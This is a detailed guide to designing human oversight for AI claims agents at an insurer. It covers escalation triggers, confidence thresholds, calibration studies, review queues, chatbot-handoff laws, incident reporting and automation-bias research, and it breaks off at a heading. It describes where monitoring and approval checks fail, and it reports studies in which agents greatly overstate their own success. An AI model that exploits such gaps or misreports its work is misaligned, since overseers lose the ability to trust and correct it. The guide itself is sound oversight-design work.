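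The insurer can use its cost rule to decide how much evidence it needs. With a loss of €300 and a 60% catch rate, having a checker approve the average payment costs more than it saves once the agent's error rate falls below about 1.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the insurer would need about 270 payments in a row with no errors found if its checkers caught every error, or about 450 if they caught 60%. An agent handling hundreds of payments a day could reach either total in a day or two. But those days might include no storm claims, no foreign bank accounts and no month-end rush, so the insurer should also require several weeks of work covering the main types of claim.

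A serious mistake should count for more than its share of the error rate. One payment of €40,000 to a stranger is reason to delay the next stage, even if the other 449 payments were correct.

Evidence of an agent's reliability applies only to the model version that produced it. When the vendor replaces the model behind the payment agent, the insurer should return to approving every payment until the new version has built up its own record. If the weekly sample later contains more errors than the current level of oversight allows, the platform should restore the approval points immediately, before the insurer investigates.

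## Escalating a case from the software to a person

An oversight level determines which kinds of action wait for a person, but it can't anticipate every case. The widow who answers the agent's letter to say that the policyholder has died needs a person even if the insurer lets the agent handle small claims alone. Her case should go through six steps:

1. Trigger: the platform finds a mention of a death in her reply, and a fixed rule stops the agent's work on the claim.
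2. Choice of recipient: the platform sends the case to a handler who has training in bereavement and the authority to change who receives the money.
3. Information: the handler gets the widow's message, the policy, the reason for the escalation, and a list of what the agent has done and was about to do.
4. Time limit: the handler has until the end of the working day. If nobody has opened the case two hours before then, a supervisor gets it too.
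5. Decision: the handler phones the widow, stops a payment to the policyholder's account and explains which document to send.
6. Return: the platform records the decision and lets the agent resume, but only to file the document when it arrives.

A case about payees should go to a handler with authority over them, even if another handler is free sooner, because a handler without that authority would have to escalate it again. A complaint about a denial shouldn't go back to the handler who signed the denial.

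Returning the case to the agent also needs care, because its earlier plan is out of date. In Tallam's proposed design, an escalation suspends the agent until the chosen person responds. That person can approve or reject the proposed action, rewrite it, or let the agent continue with fewer permissions, as the handler does here.

### Five triggers

| Trigger | Example at the insurer | What it misses |
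|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Triage is only 70% sure of its recommendation | Mistakes the model is sure about |
| Fixed rule | A letter mentions a death, an injury or a lawyer | Cases nobody thought of when writing the rules |
| Request | A claimant asks for a person | People who don't know that they can ask |
| Unusual pattern | Five claims in a week name the same bank account | Mistakes that look ordinary |
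| Repeated failure | The agent misunderstands a claimant twice | A first mistake that nobody notices |

Fixed rules are the easiest to test and explain, and they don't depend on the model detecting its own errors. But they can still miss cases because of wording, as when a rule that looks for "died" doesn't match "my late husband".

Unusual patterns produce many false alarms. After a water main bursts, 60 claims from one street may look like fraud. The trigger for repeated failure is simpler because the platform only has to count failures, much as Claude Code counts blocked actions before it asks the user. The insurer should use all five triggers and let any one escalate a case. Only the confidence trigger has to be set by calculation.

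### How confident is confident enough

C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. It compares the expected cost of letting the software decide with the cost of asking a person. Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer €100, a review costs €6, and the software has a probability p of being right. For now, assume that reviewers are always right. The insurer should escalate when:

(1 − p) × €100 > €6

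A €6 review is worthwhile whenever the software's confidence, p, is below 94%. At 90% confidence, the software's decision has an expected cost of €10, so the case should go to review. At 97%, the expected cost is only €3, so the software should go ahead. Chow's rule applies to each case separately, whereas the earlier cost rule for prior approval applied to a whole use case and used its average error rate.

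Reviewers also make mistakes. If they err in 10% of cases, an escalated case costs €6 for the review plus an average of €10 for the reviewer's errors. The insurer should then escalate when:

(1 − p) × €100 > €16

If reviewers err in 10% of cases, the confidence threshold for escalation falls to 84%. At 90% confidence, the software's answer and the reviewer's are equally likely to be wrong, so a review would cost €6 without reducing the risk of error. This assumes that reviewers err equally often on every case, but cases in which the software has low confidence are probably harder for people too. If reviewers err in 20% of those, the threshold falls to 74%.

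The costs also vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule with a separate review cost for each case. An injury claim with 200 pages of medical records might cost €40 to review. If a wrong decision would cost €2,000 and reviewers are always right, the threshold is 98%. A single threshold for the whole platform would therefore send too many small claims to people and too few large ones.

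To decide whether to escalate a case, the software only has to determine correctly whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, but according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later researchers found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong.

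### Whether a model's confidence is reliable

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on about 95% of the claims for which it reports 95% confidence. If it is right on only 80% of them, Chow's rule with a threshold of 94% would still let them all through, at an average cost of €20 each, when a review would cost €6. On 1,000 such claims, the insurer would lose €14,000 compared with reviewing them.

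Some language models are well calibrated and others are worse than useless. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had each model state the probability that its answer was right. They graded the models by Brier score, which is the average of:

(stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing.

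Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, so stronger models released since may do better still. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. A vendor that switches to a cheaper model could make the insurer's threshold unreliable without changing anything the handlers can see.

Agents that judge whole tasks appear to be much too confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks and then had each model estimate whether its own solutions worked:

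| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. Asking models for their confidence partway through the task didn't help much. Confidence usually fell as GPT and Claude worked, but about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a drop in confidence would be a poor trigger for escalation.

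An insurer can correct the software's overconfidence if it has enough past cases with known answers. If the software is right on 80% of the claims it marks as 95% confident, the platform can treat 95% as 80%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a correction of this kind cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 16–27 percentage points to about three or less.

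However, this correction can't help a model that gives good and bad work the same score. In the coding tests, a randomly chosen successful solution had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one only 51% to 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. After correction, such a model might report about 35% for every task, which is accurate on average, but Chow's rule would then escalate every task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents overconfident but considered their scores useful for ranking cases. The insurer has to find out whether the scores are useful for ranking its own claims.

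The platform should apply the threshold itself rather than rely on an instruction telling the model to escalate when it is less than 94% sure. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point.

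Larger models may follow the number better, but *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that heavier penalties for mistakes hardly changed how often models abstained. Applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards gave better results. Moon reports that a score correction fitted on one set of trivia questions worked poorly on another. If the insurer fits its correction on water damage claims, it should test the correction again before using it on theft claims.

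### Learning when to defer

Instead of setting a fixed threshold, the platform could use reviewers' decisions to learn when to defer to them. But it would learn only from the cases it escalates. If the first three claims at some confidence level happen to be right, the platform may stop escalating claims at that level, and reviewers would never see that a third of them are wrong.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, propose a method that allows for this. It starts with a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level, so it escalates more at first, and raises the estimate as reviews come in. It also takes the queue into account. The rule is to escalate when:

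accuracy < 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

This is Chow's rule, except that the cost of escalating a case includes the delay it causes for other cases. If a review costs €6 and the longer queue adds €4, the insurer's threshold falls from 94% to 90%. The busier the reviewers are, the more doubtful a case has to be before the software escalates it.

Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by having a small model answer each question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed. Agreement was a useful guide to correctness on mathematics questions but almost no use on medical exam questions, where the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. Treating agreement as the actual probability of being right on the medical questions led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method.

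The queue was simulated and its experts were always right, so the results don't show how the method would work with tired claims handlers. One-sided feedback is still a real problem, which the insurer can reduce by also reviewing a random sample of the claims for which the software's confidence was high.

### When cases arrive faster than people can review them

Suppose the platform escalates 400 claims a day and handlers have time for 300. After five working days, 500 claims are waiting, and a new claim will wait nearly two days. The handlers may also have extra work if the insurer has switched off another feature.

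The insurer could add staff. At €40 an hour, a €6 review takes nine minutes, so 100 more reviews a day take 15 hours, or two handlers' working days. Adding two handlers would stop the queue from growing but leave the 500 claims already in it. Clearing those within a week would take two more handlers for that week.

Lowering the threshold works immediately. Suppose 100 of the daily escalations have a confidence between 90% and 94%, with an average of 92%. If the insurer lets them through, each has an expected cost of €8 but saves a €6 review. The insurer loses about €200 a day compared with reviewing them, which is reasonable during a storm but not for a whole year. This calculation holds only if the confidence scores are calibrated. If the software is right on only 75% of these claims, the loss is €1,900 a day.

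The third option is to rank the queue by expected harm, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost. A claim with 93% confidence and €5,000 at stake has an expected harm of €350, so it ranks above one with 60% confidence and €50 at stake, which has an expected harm of €20. Ranking costs almost nothing and protects the people with most to lose, but it doesn't shorten the queue. If 100 more claims arrive each day than people can review, those with the least expected harm will never reach the top. To prevent this, the insurer could move claims to the front after three days.

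Ranking is always worthwhile. Lowering the threshold suits a short surge, but if the queue is still growing after a few weeks, the insurer needs more staff or a better model.

### When nobody answers

A time limit is useful only if something sensible happens when it runs out. Software can proceed, stay stopped or ask somebody else. The right choice depends on how hard the action is to undo and how much harm waiting would do:

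| Action waiting for an answer | What the platform should do when time runs out |
|---|---|
| Correct a typing error in a claim note | Make the change and tell the handler |
| Pay €5,000 to a new bank account | Stay stopped and pass the case to a supervisor |
| Pay for a hotel for a family with no roof | Pay for one night within a fixed limit and call the person on duty |

Silence must not count as approval for actions that are hard to undo, because it doesn't show that anybody considered the request. The reviewer may be ill, or the message may be in the wrong inbox. Approval by silence also removes the check when reviewers are busiest. If 400 payment requests arrived each day and reviewers could handle only 300, the platform would approve 100 payments a day that nobody had read.

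A vendor's wording may not make clear whether the software will wait for a person's answer. In Tallam's design, an escalation waits for an answer, but a "pause" can have a time limit, after which the agent resumes. A third option, "defer", makes the system reconsider at its deadline, often by escalating. An insurer whose vendor offers to "pause" large payments should ask what happens when the pause ends.

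Keeping the software stopped can also do harm, as in the case of the family without a roof. The insurer should therefore decide in advance on a small, affordable action for urgent cases, and keep a list of people to call in order. If the last person on the list doesn't answer, the case stays open, and the claimant should get an honest estimate of the delay.

### Handing people from a chatbot to staff

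Most of the evidence on what happens when people can't get from the software to a person comes from customer service. The Lending Standards Board's *Customer outcomes in digital communication journeys* (2025) describes 190 test conversations that mystery shoppers held with ten UK banks and lenders. Of the shoppers who dealt with a chatbot, 59% found it unhelpful or very unhelpful, and 46% weren't confident about what to do next. Of those who reached a person by chat, 82% were confident. One shopper had to rephrase a question or choose from a list eight times before the chatbot offered a person.

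All the shoppers were fairly comfortable with technology, so other people may find it harder. But many of these chatbots used fixed menus, and newer software may understand more. The study also found that chatbots were worse at noticing when somebody needed particular help. Shoppers felt that signs of financial difficulty had been noticed in 73% of live chats but only 57% of chatbot conversations. For signs of vulnerability, such as illness, the figures were 50% and 31%. The insurer therefore shouldn't rely on its agent to recognise every widow who needs a person but doesn't ask for one.

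Larger surveys also found that customers want to be able to reach a person. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 individual and business users of customer service, and 87% considered this option essential, although half also said that companies' use of generative AI made things easier. A month later, Gartner (2026) reported that only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025), a survey by the software company Qualtrics, found that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, almost four times the rate for AI use in general.

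Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* reports findings from Citizens Advice, a UK advice charity. Among people who dealt with essential services without access to a human adviser, 44% had delays in solving their problem and 14% gave up. Unless somebody follows up, an insurer can't tell from its records whether the chatbot solved a claimant's problem or the claimant gave up.

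These figures describe what people experienced or wanted, but don't show how often a handover led to a better result. Some people would rather not be handed over. One participant in research for Ofcom's *Consumers using AI to help manage their telecoms services* described not having to talk to people as "my idea of heaven". Offering the choice of a person at every stage serves both these customers and those who want a handover better than transferring everybody.

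Vendors have started to build escalation into their software. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, Salesforce's software can offer to transfer a customer to a person after a fixed time without a solution, and Genesys can pass the full history to whoever takes over. Without that history, the widow would have to explain the death again. The insurer should also look at how the vendor charges, because a vendor that earns a fee only when its chatbot finishes a conversation alone has a reason to make the option of reaching a person hard to find.

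### What regulators require

California has passed the most detailed law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) covers businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. During business hours, they must let customers ask for a person through a simple command or menu choice. They must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or book an appointment within one business day. They must also try to keep each later wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour.

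The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a company doesn't break it just by missing a time limit, according to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a fixed time limit would push staff to end calls early to reach the next caller, PYMNTS reports.

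New York City proposed rules in October 2026 that would require companies to offer a single-step transfer to a person, such as a button, and other ways to get human help when the queue is unreasonably long. Companies would also have to keep records of customer service conversations for at least three years. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* also reports that law professor Adam Levitin doubts staff can solve problems if they have to follow a script or lack authority. Regulators can measure how quickly staff answer much more easily than whether they can change a decision.

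The Dutch consumer and data protection authorities warned in October 2025 that chatbots were increasingly trapping people in loops. Srivastava's *Trapped in the bot loop* reports that the authorities believe existing consumer law already requires human contact, and that they want the EU to write this into the planned Digital Fairness Act. Ireland has had a narrower rule, based on an EU directive, since 3 July 2026. Polish Express' *Masz prawo do rozmowy z człowiekiem* reports that people buying financial services, including insurance, online or by phone can ask for a person while deciding whether to buy. The widow has already bought her policy, so this rule may not help her with a claim.

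### From the customer to the vendor

Some problems are beyond the insurer's own staff. If triage starts to misread plumbers' reports, handlers can correct individual claims, but only the vendor can repair the model. The contract should set out how urgent each kind of problem is and how fast the vendor must act. The times below are examples that the insurer might propose:

| Level | Example | First reply | Next step |
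|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent is paying the wrong people and the insurer can't stop it | 15 minutes, day or night | Vendor stops the agent within an hour |
| 2 | Triage is wrongly denying claims | 1 hour, day or night | Earlier version running within a day |
| 3 | Summaries leave out the date of loss | 1 working day | Repair within 10 working days |
| 4 | A label on the screen is unclear | 5 working days | Change in a later release |

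Support contracts often base severity levels on whether the software is running. That works badly for AI, because a triage model can wrongly deny 100 claims a day while running normally. The levels should depend on the harm to claimants. The insurer should set the level when it reports a problem, and the vendor can dispute it afterwards. Otherwise they may argue for the first hour about whether the problem is urgent.

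The contract needs separate deadlines for the vendor's first reply and for the repair. The vendor may depend on the model's developer, who has made no promise to the insurer, so a deadline for stopping a feature or restoring an earlier version is more realistic than one for correcting the model. The insurer can test the arrangement by warning the vendor that a test will take place that month, then reporting a practice level 1 problem on a Saturday night.

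The insurer should save the evidence before anyone tries to reproduce the fault, because a language model may give a different answer the second time. For each affected claim, it should keep:

- the platform's stored record of the recommendation, including the inputs, model version and settings
- the log of the agent's tool calls and their results
- what staff saw, what they did and when they told the vendor

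A few clear examples help the vendor more than a general complaint that triage has worsened. The insurer should remove names and medical details the vendor doesn't need, and keep full copies itself. It should also ask the vendor to suspend any automatic deletion of the relevant logs.

### Reporting serious incidents

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act adds a duty to tell the authorities about serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Article 26 requires a customer that identifies one to inform the provider immediately.

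Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

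If the customer can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the customer. An insurer with only a general support address for its vendor could therefore become responsible for the report that the article requires.

The article also requires the provider to inform the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This may conflict with the insurer's wish for a quick correction. Switching off the faulty version and keeping a copy would stop the harm and preserve the evidence.

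These duties should have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply. In the meantime, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires insurers and other financial companies in the EU to report major IT incidents, whether or not AI was involved.

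## How well people use their power to override

A handler who can override the software may still decide wrongly. Overrides are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether they helped.

Suppose triage software makes 1,000 recommendations to approve or deny a claim, and 50 are wrong. Handlers override 60 recommendations. Thirty of those overrides correct an error, and the other 30 turn a right answer into a wrong one. Handlers have also missed 20 errors, so 50 decisions are still wrong. The overrides haven't reduced the number of errors, although an override rate of 6% might look like healthy scepticism.

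The insurer needs two other measures:

- **Share of errors caught:** handlers corrected 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%.
- **Share of overrides that were right:** 30 of the 60 overrides, or 50%.

Suppose handlers override 60 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 6%, and 50 of the 1,000 are wrong. Handlers who picked the 60 at random would catch about three errors and spoil 57 right answers, leaving 104 errors. Excellent handlers with the same override rate could catch all 50 errors and spoil only ten right answers.

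When the only choices are "approve" and "deny", overriding reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Even at half or below, it can be worthwhile if the errors it catches are more expensive than the ones it causes. For example, if catching a wrong payment saves €300 and holding a correct one costs €40, then 30 good overrides save €9,000 and 30 bad ones cost €1,200.

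Handlers who help today may do harm once the software improves. Suppose they always catch 60% of errors and always spoil about 3.2% of right answers, as in the first example:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 28 | 68 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 12 | 31 | 39 |

With the best software in the table, review nearly doubles the number of errors. Real handlers might override less as they saw fewer mistakes, but they might also read less carefully. The insurer should therefore measure the handlers' work again after each major update.

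### Finding out which overrides were right

The platform's override record shows what a handler changed and why, but not whether the change was right. To find out, the insurer can take a random sample of claims where handlers overrode the score and claims where they accepted it, and have experienced staff decide them again without seeing the score or the first decision. The insurer should count payments made as a favour separately, because these aren't corrections.

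An override rate alone doesn't show whether an alert is useful or whether people were right to override it. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied software that warned US clinicians about possible problems with outpatients' prescriptions. The clinicians overrode about 78% of the alerts about kidney function and 77% of those about allergies. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

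Judges who override an algorithm at similar rates can get very different results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large US city. An algorithm predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations for low-risk defendants and 54% of the detention recommendations for high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

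Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes from the results of more lenient judges. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a strict judge wouldn't look more accurate just by detaining more people.

On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

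The better and weaker judges overrode at similar rates and for similar defendants, but they used different information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

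An insurer has a similar problem with missing outcomes. It may eventually learn that it paid a fraudulent claim, but it may never learn that it denied an honest one. The sample should therefore include plenty of denials.

### When people follow wrong advice

Experts can follow bad advice even on work they do every day. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. For each one, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

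When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20%. The most experienced radiologists' share fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a working product, so these figures don't show how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice.

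Doctors trained to question AI can also be misled. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations.

Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors and scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, which was not enough to prevent the errors from lowering scores. Because there was no untrained group, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

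People catch some errors much more easily than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the US to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as the work of an AI but had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for a valid figure.

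The insurer might find the same pattern. A handler can easily see that a repair estimate is for €4,200 while the invoice is for €2,400, but needs to know the policy to notice that the score is based on a misapplied exclusion for slow leaks.

Agents' work is also harder to review because the reviewer may have to follow a long series of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of ways to show people what an agent had done. People missed small but important errors in a detailed list of steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. An insurer therefore can't tell from handlers' speed and confidence alone whether a new screen has made them more accurate.

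People also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 US physicians. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. So a campaign that simply tells handlers to distrust AI could make decisions worse.

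### An experiment on discrimination

People often expect human oversight to stop software from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does.

The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. They used the results to train two kinds of model. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality to predict how well an applicant would perform, while a "fair" AI left them out.

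Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. The researchers told those with AI how it treated gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic one. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

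The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Although they rejected the AI's recommendations almost as often as they accepted them, its bias still changed who got the job or loan, which can happen when a weak influence always pushes in the same direction.

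Most of the professionals would have earned more in the experiment by always following either AI. That advantage may be inflated because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on. The tasks were also much simpler than judging a real borrower or employee. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against assuming that people will remove a known bias just because the software lets them.

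In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

The insurer could compare the share of errors that handlers catch for different groups of claimants. If triage wrongly denies equal numbers of claims from two districts, but handlers correct 70% of the errors in one and 40% in the other, human review has introduced an inequality that testing the software alone would not reveal.

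### The dispute over compulsory oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), US researcher Ben Green examines 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable because an agency can point to the person who signs each decision. He would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use it.

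The economist Johannes Walter (2023) similarly argues that people should oversee AI only in uses where evidence shows that their oversight prevents harm. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Walter complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

The legal scholar Melanie Fink doubts that Article 14 of the EU AI Act can work as written, and the discrimination experiment gives some reason to agree. Article 14 requires vendors to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but directly warning the professionals about the generic AI didn't make them less likely to follow it. Article 14 also requires software that people can effectively oversee, but a vendor could provide an override button, a warning and good instructions without anyone measuring how many errors a customer's staff catch.

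The best evidence for the defenders comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. For some of the highest scores, the software marked the investigation "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

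A technical fault then made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used records of 11,802 reports to check whether screeners noticed. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Later visits supported their choices, as more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

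The screeners were less successful when the software exaggerated the risk. They investigated 66% of all cases marked "mandatory" and 57% of those marked "mandatory" by mistake, so they overrode only 43% of the mistaken labels. A "mistake" here means that the score differed from the one the software should have shown, which could itself have been wrong about a child.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did fairly well because they heard the call, which was not an input to the software, and could look up correct records when the software had used faulty ones. The screeners had also learned the job before the software arrived. New staff who had always worked with a score might not do as well.

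These conditions explain much of the disagreement. The screeners and the best judges had useful information that the software lacked, while many people in the critics' experiments had little information beyond the software's advice and the facts it had already been given. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reached a compatible result by combining 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

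Participants' motivation may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers judging things they knew little about. But the radiologists and physicians were experts too, so expertise alone doesn't prevent automation bias.

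Evidence from ordinary workplaces is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. The hotline shows that oversight can work, but the critics are right that a customer shouldn't assume it does. At the insurer, review is most promising for claims like the burst pipe, where a handler can check the plumber's report, and least promising when a handler must guess from the same data as the model whether a claimant will commit fraud next year.

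### Testing and training reviewers

The insurer can test its handlers with planted errors, using the "forced error" mode that AESIA proposes. AESIA would have customers use it before the software goes live and in training. In its example, a system suggests the wrong dose of insulin, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose. Having to enter the dose shows whether the doctor understood the problem or only suspected one.

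A small test can't measure one handler precisely. If a handler catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The test also needs enough correct recommendations to show how often the handler wrongly overrides them.

A realistic test takes time. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the insurer needs 2,000 claims to include 100 errors. At three minutes each, that is 100 hours of work, or five hours for each of 20 handlers. The result would be a useful measure of the department but not of each handler. The insurer could save time by using a higher error rate, but handlers would soon learn to be suspicious. The errors should also vary in difficulty, since every handler would score well on a test made up of mistyped numbers.

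None of these studies shows that planted errors make reviewers more careful in later work, so the test is mainly useful as a measurement.

Training is harder to judge. The trial in Pakistan shows that general lessons about AI may not be enough, and Walter notes that little research exists on how to improve people's judgment of AI advice. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the useful facts that the algorithm doesn't consider, but didn't test this. The insurer could do something similar by showing handlers real claims that triage got wrong, and later telling them which of their own overrides were right.

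Warnings about particular cases look more promising than general ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six invented patients, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light rating for each recommendation, based on the combined judgments of three other models.

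Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped. At the insurer, a second model might also make the same mistakes as triage, and a green light would then give handlers false confidence.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

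Another remedy is to have handlers record their own decision before the platform shows the score. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that lay people and physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first.

Recording a claims handler's decision before and after they see the AI's recommendation shows what the AI changed. If the handler first writes "approve", sees that the AI recommends "deny" and then wrongly denies the claim, the insurer knows that the recommendation caused the error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes such switches from a right judgment to a wrong one as a way to separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes.

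The main drawback is that deciding every claim without the score would take as many staff hours as switching triage off, which would remove much of the reason for buying the software. Doing this for a random 5% of claims would take only five hours a day. The insurer could also do it for every claim with a large amount at stake, and send the claim to a second handler when the first handler and the score disagree.

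Hiding only the less certain recommendations would be cheaper, but it can create new errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this approach reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more patients who had the condition. If the insurer hides uncertain fraud warnings, it should make sure that handlers don't take a blank space to mean "no fraud".

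### Requiring reasons and allowing time

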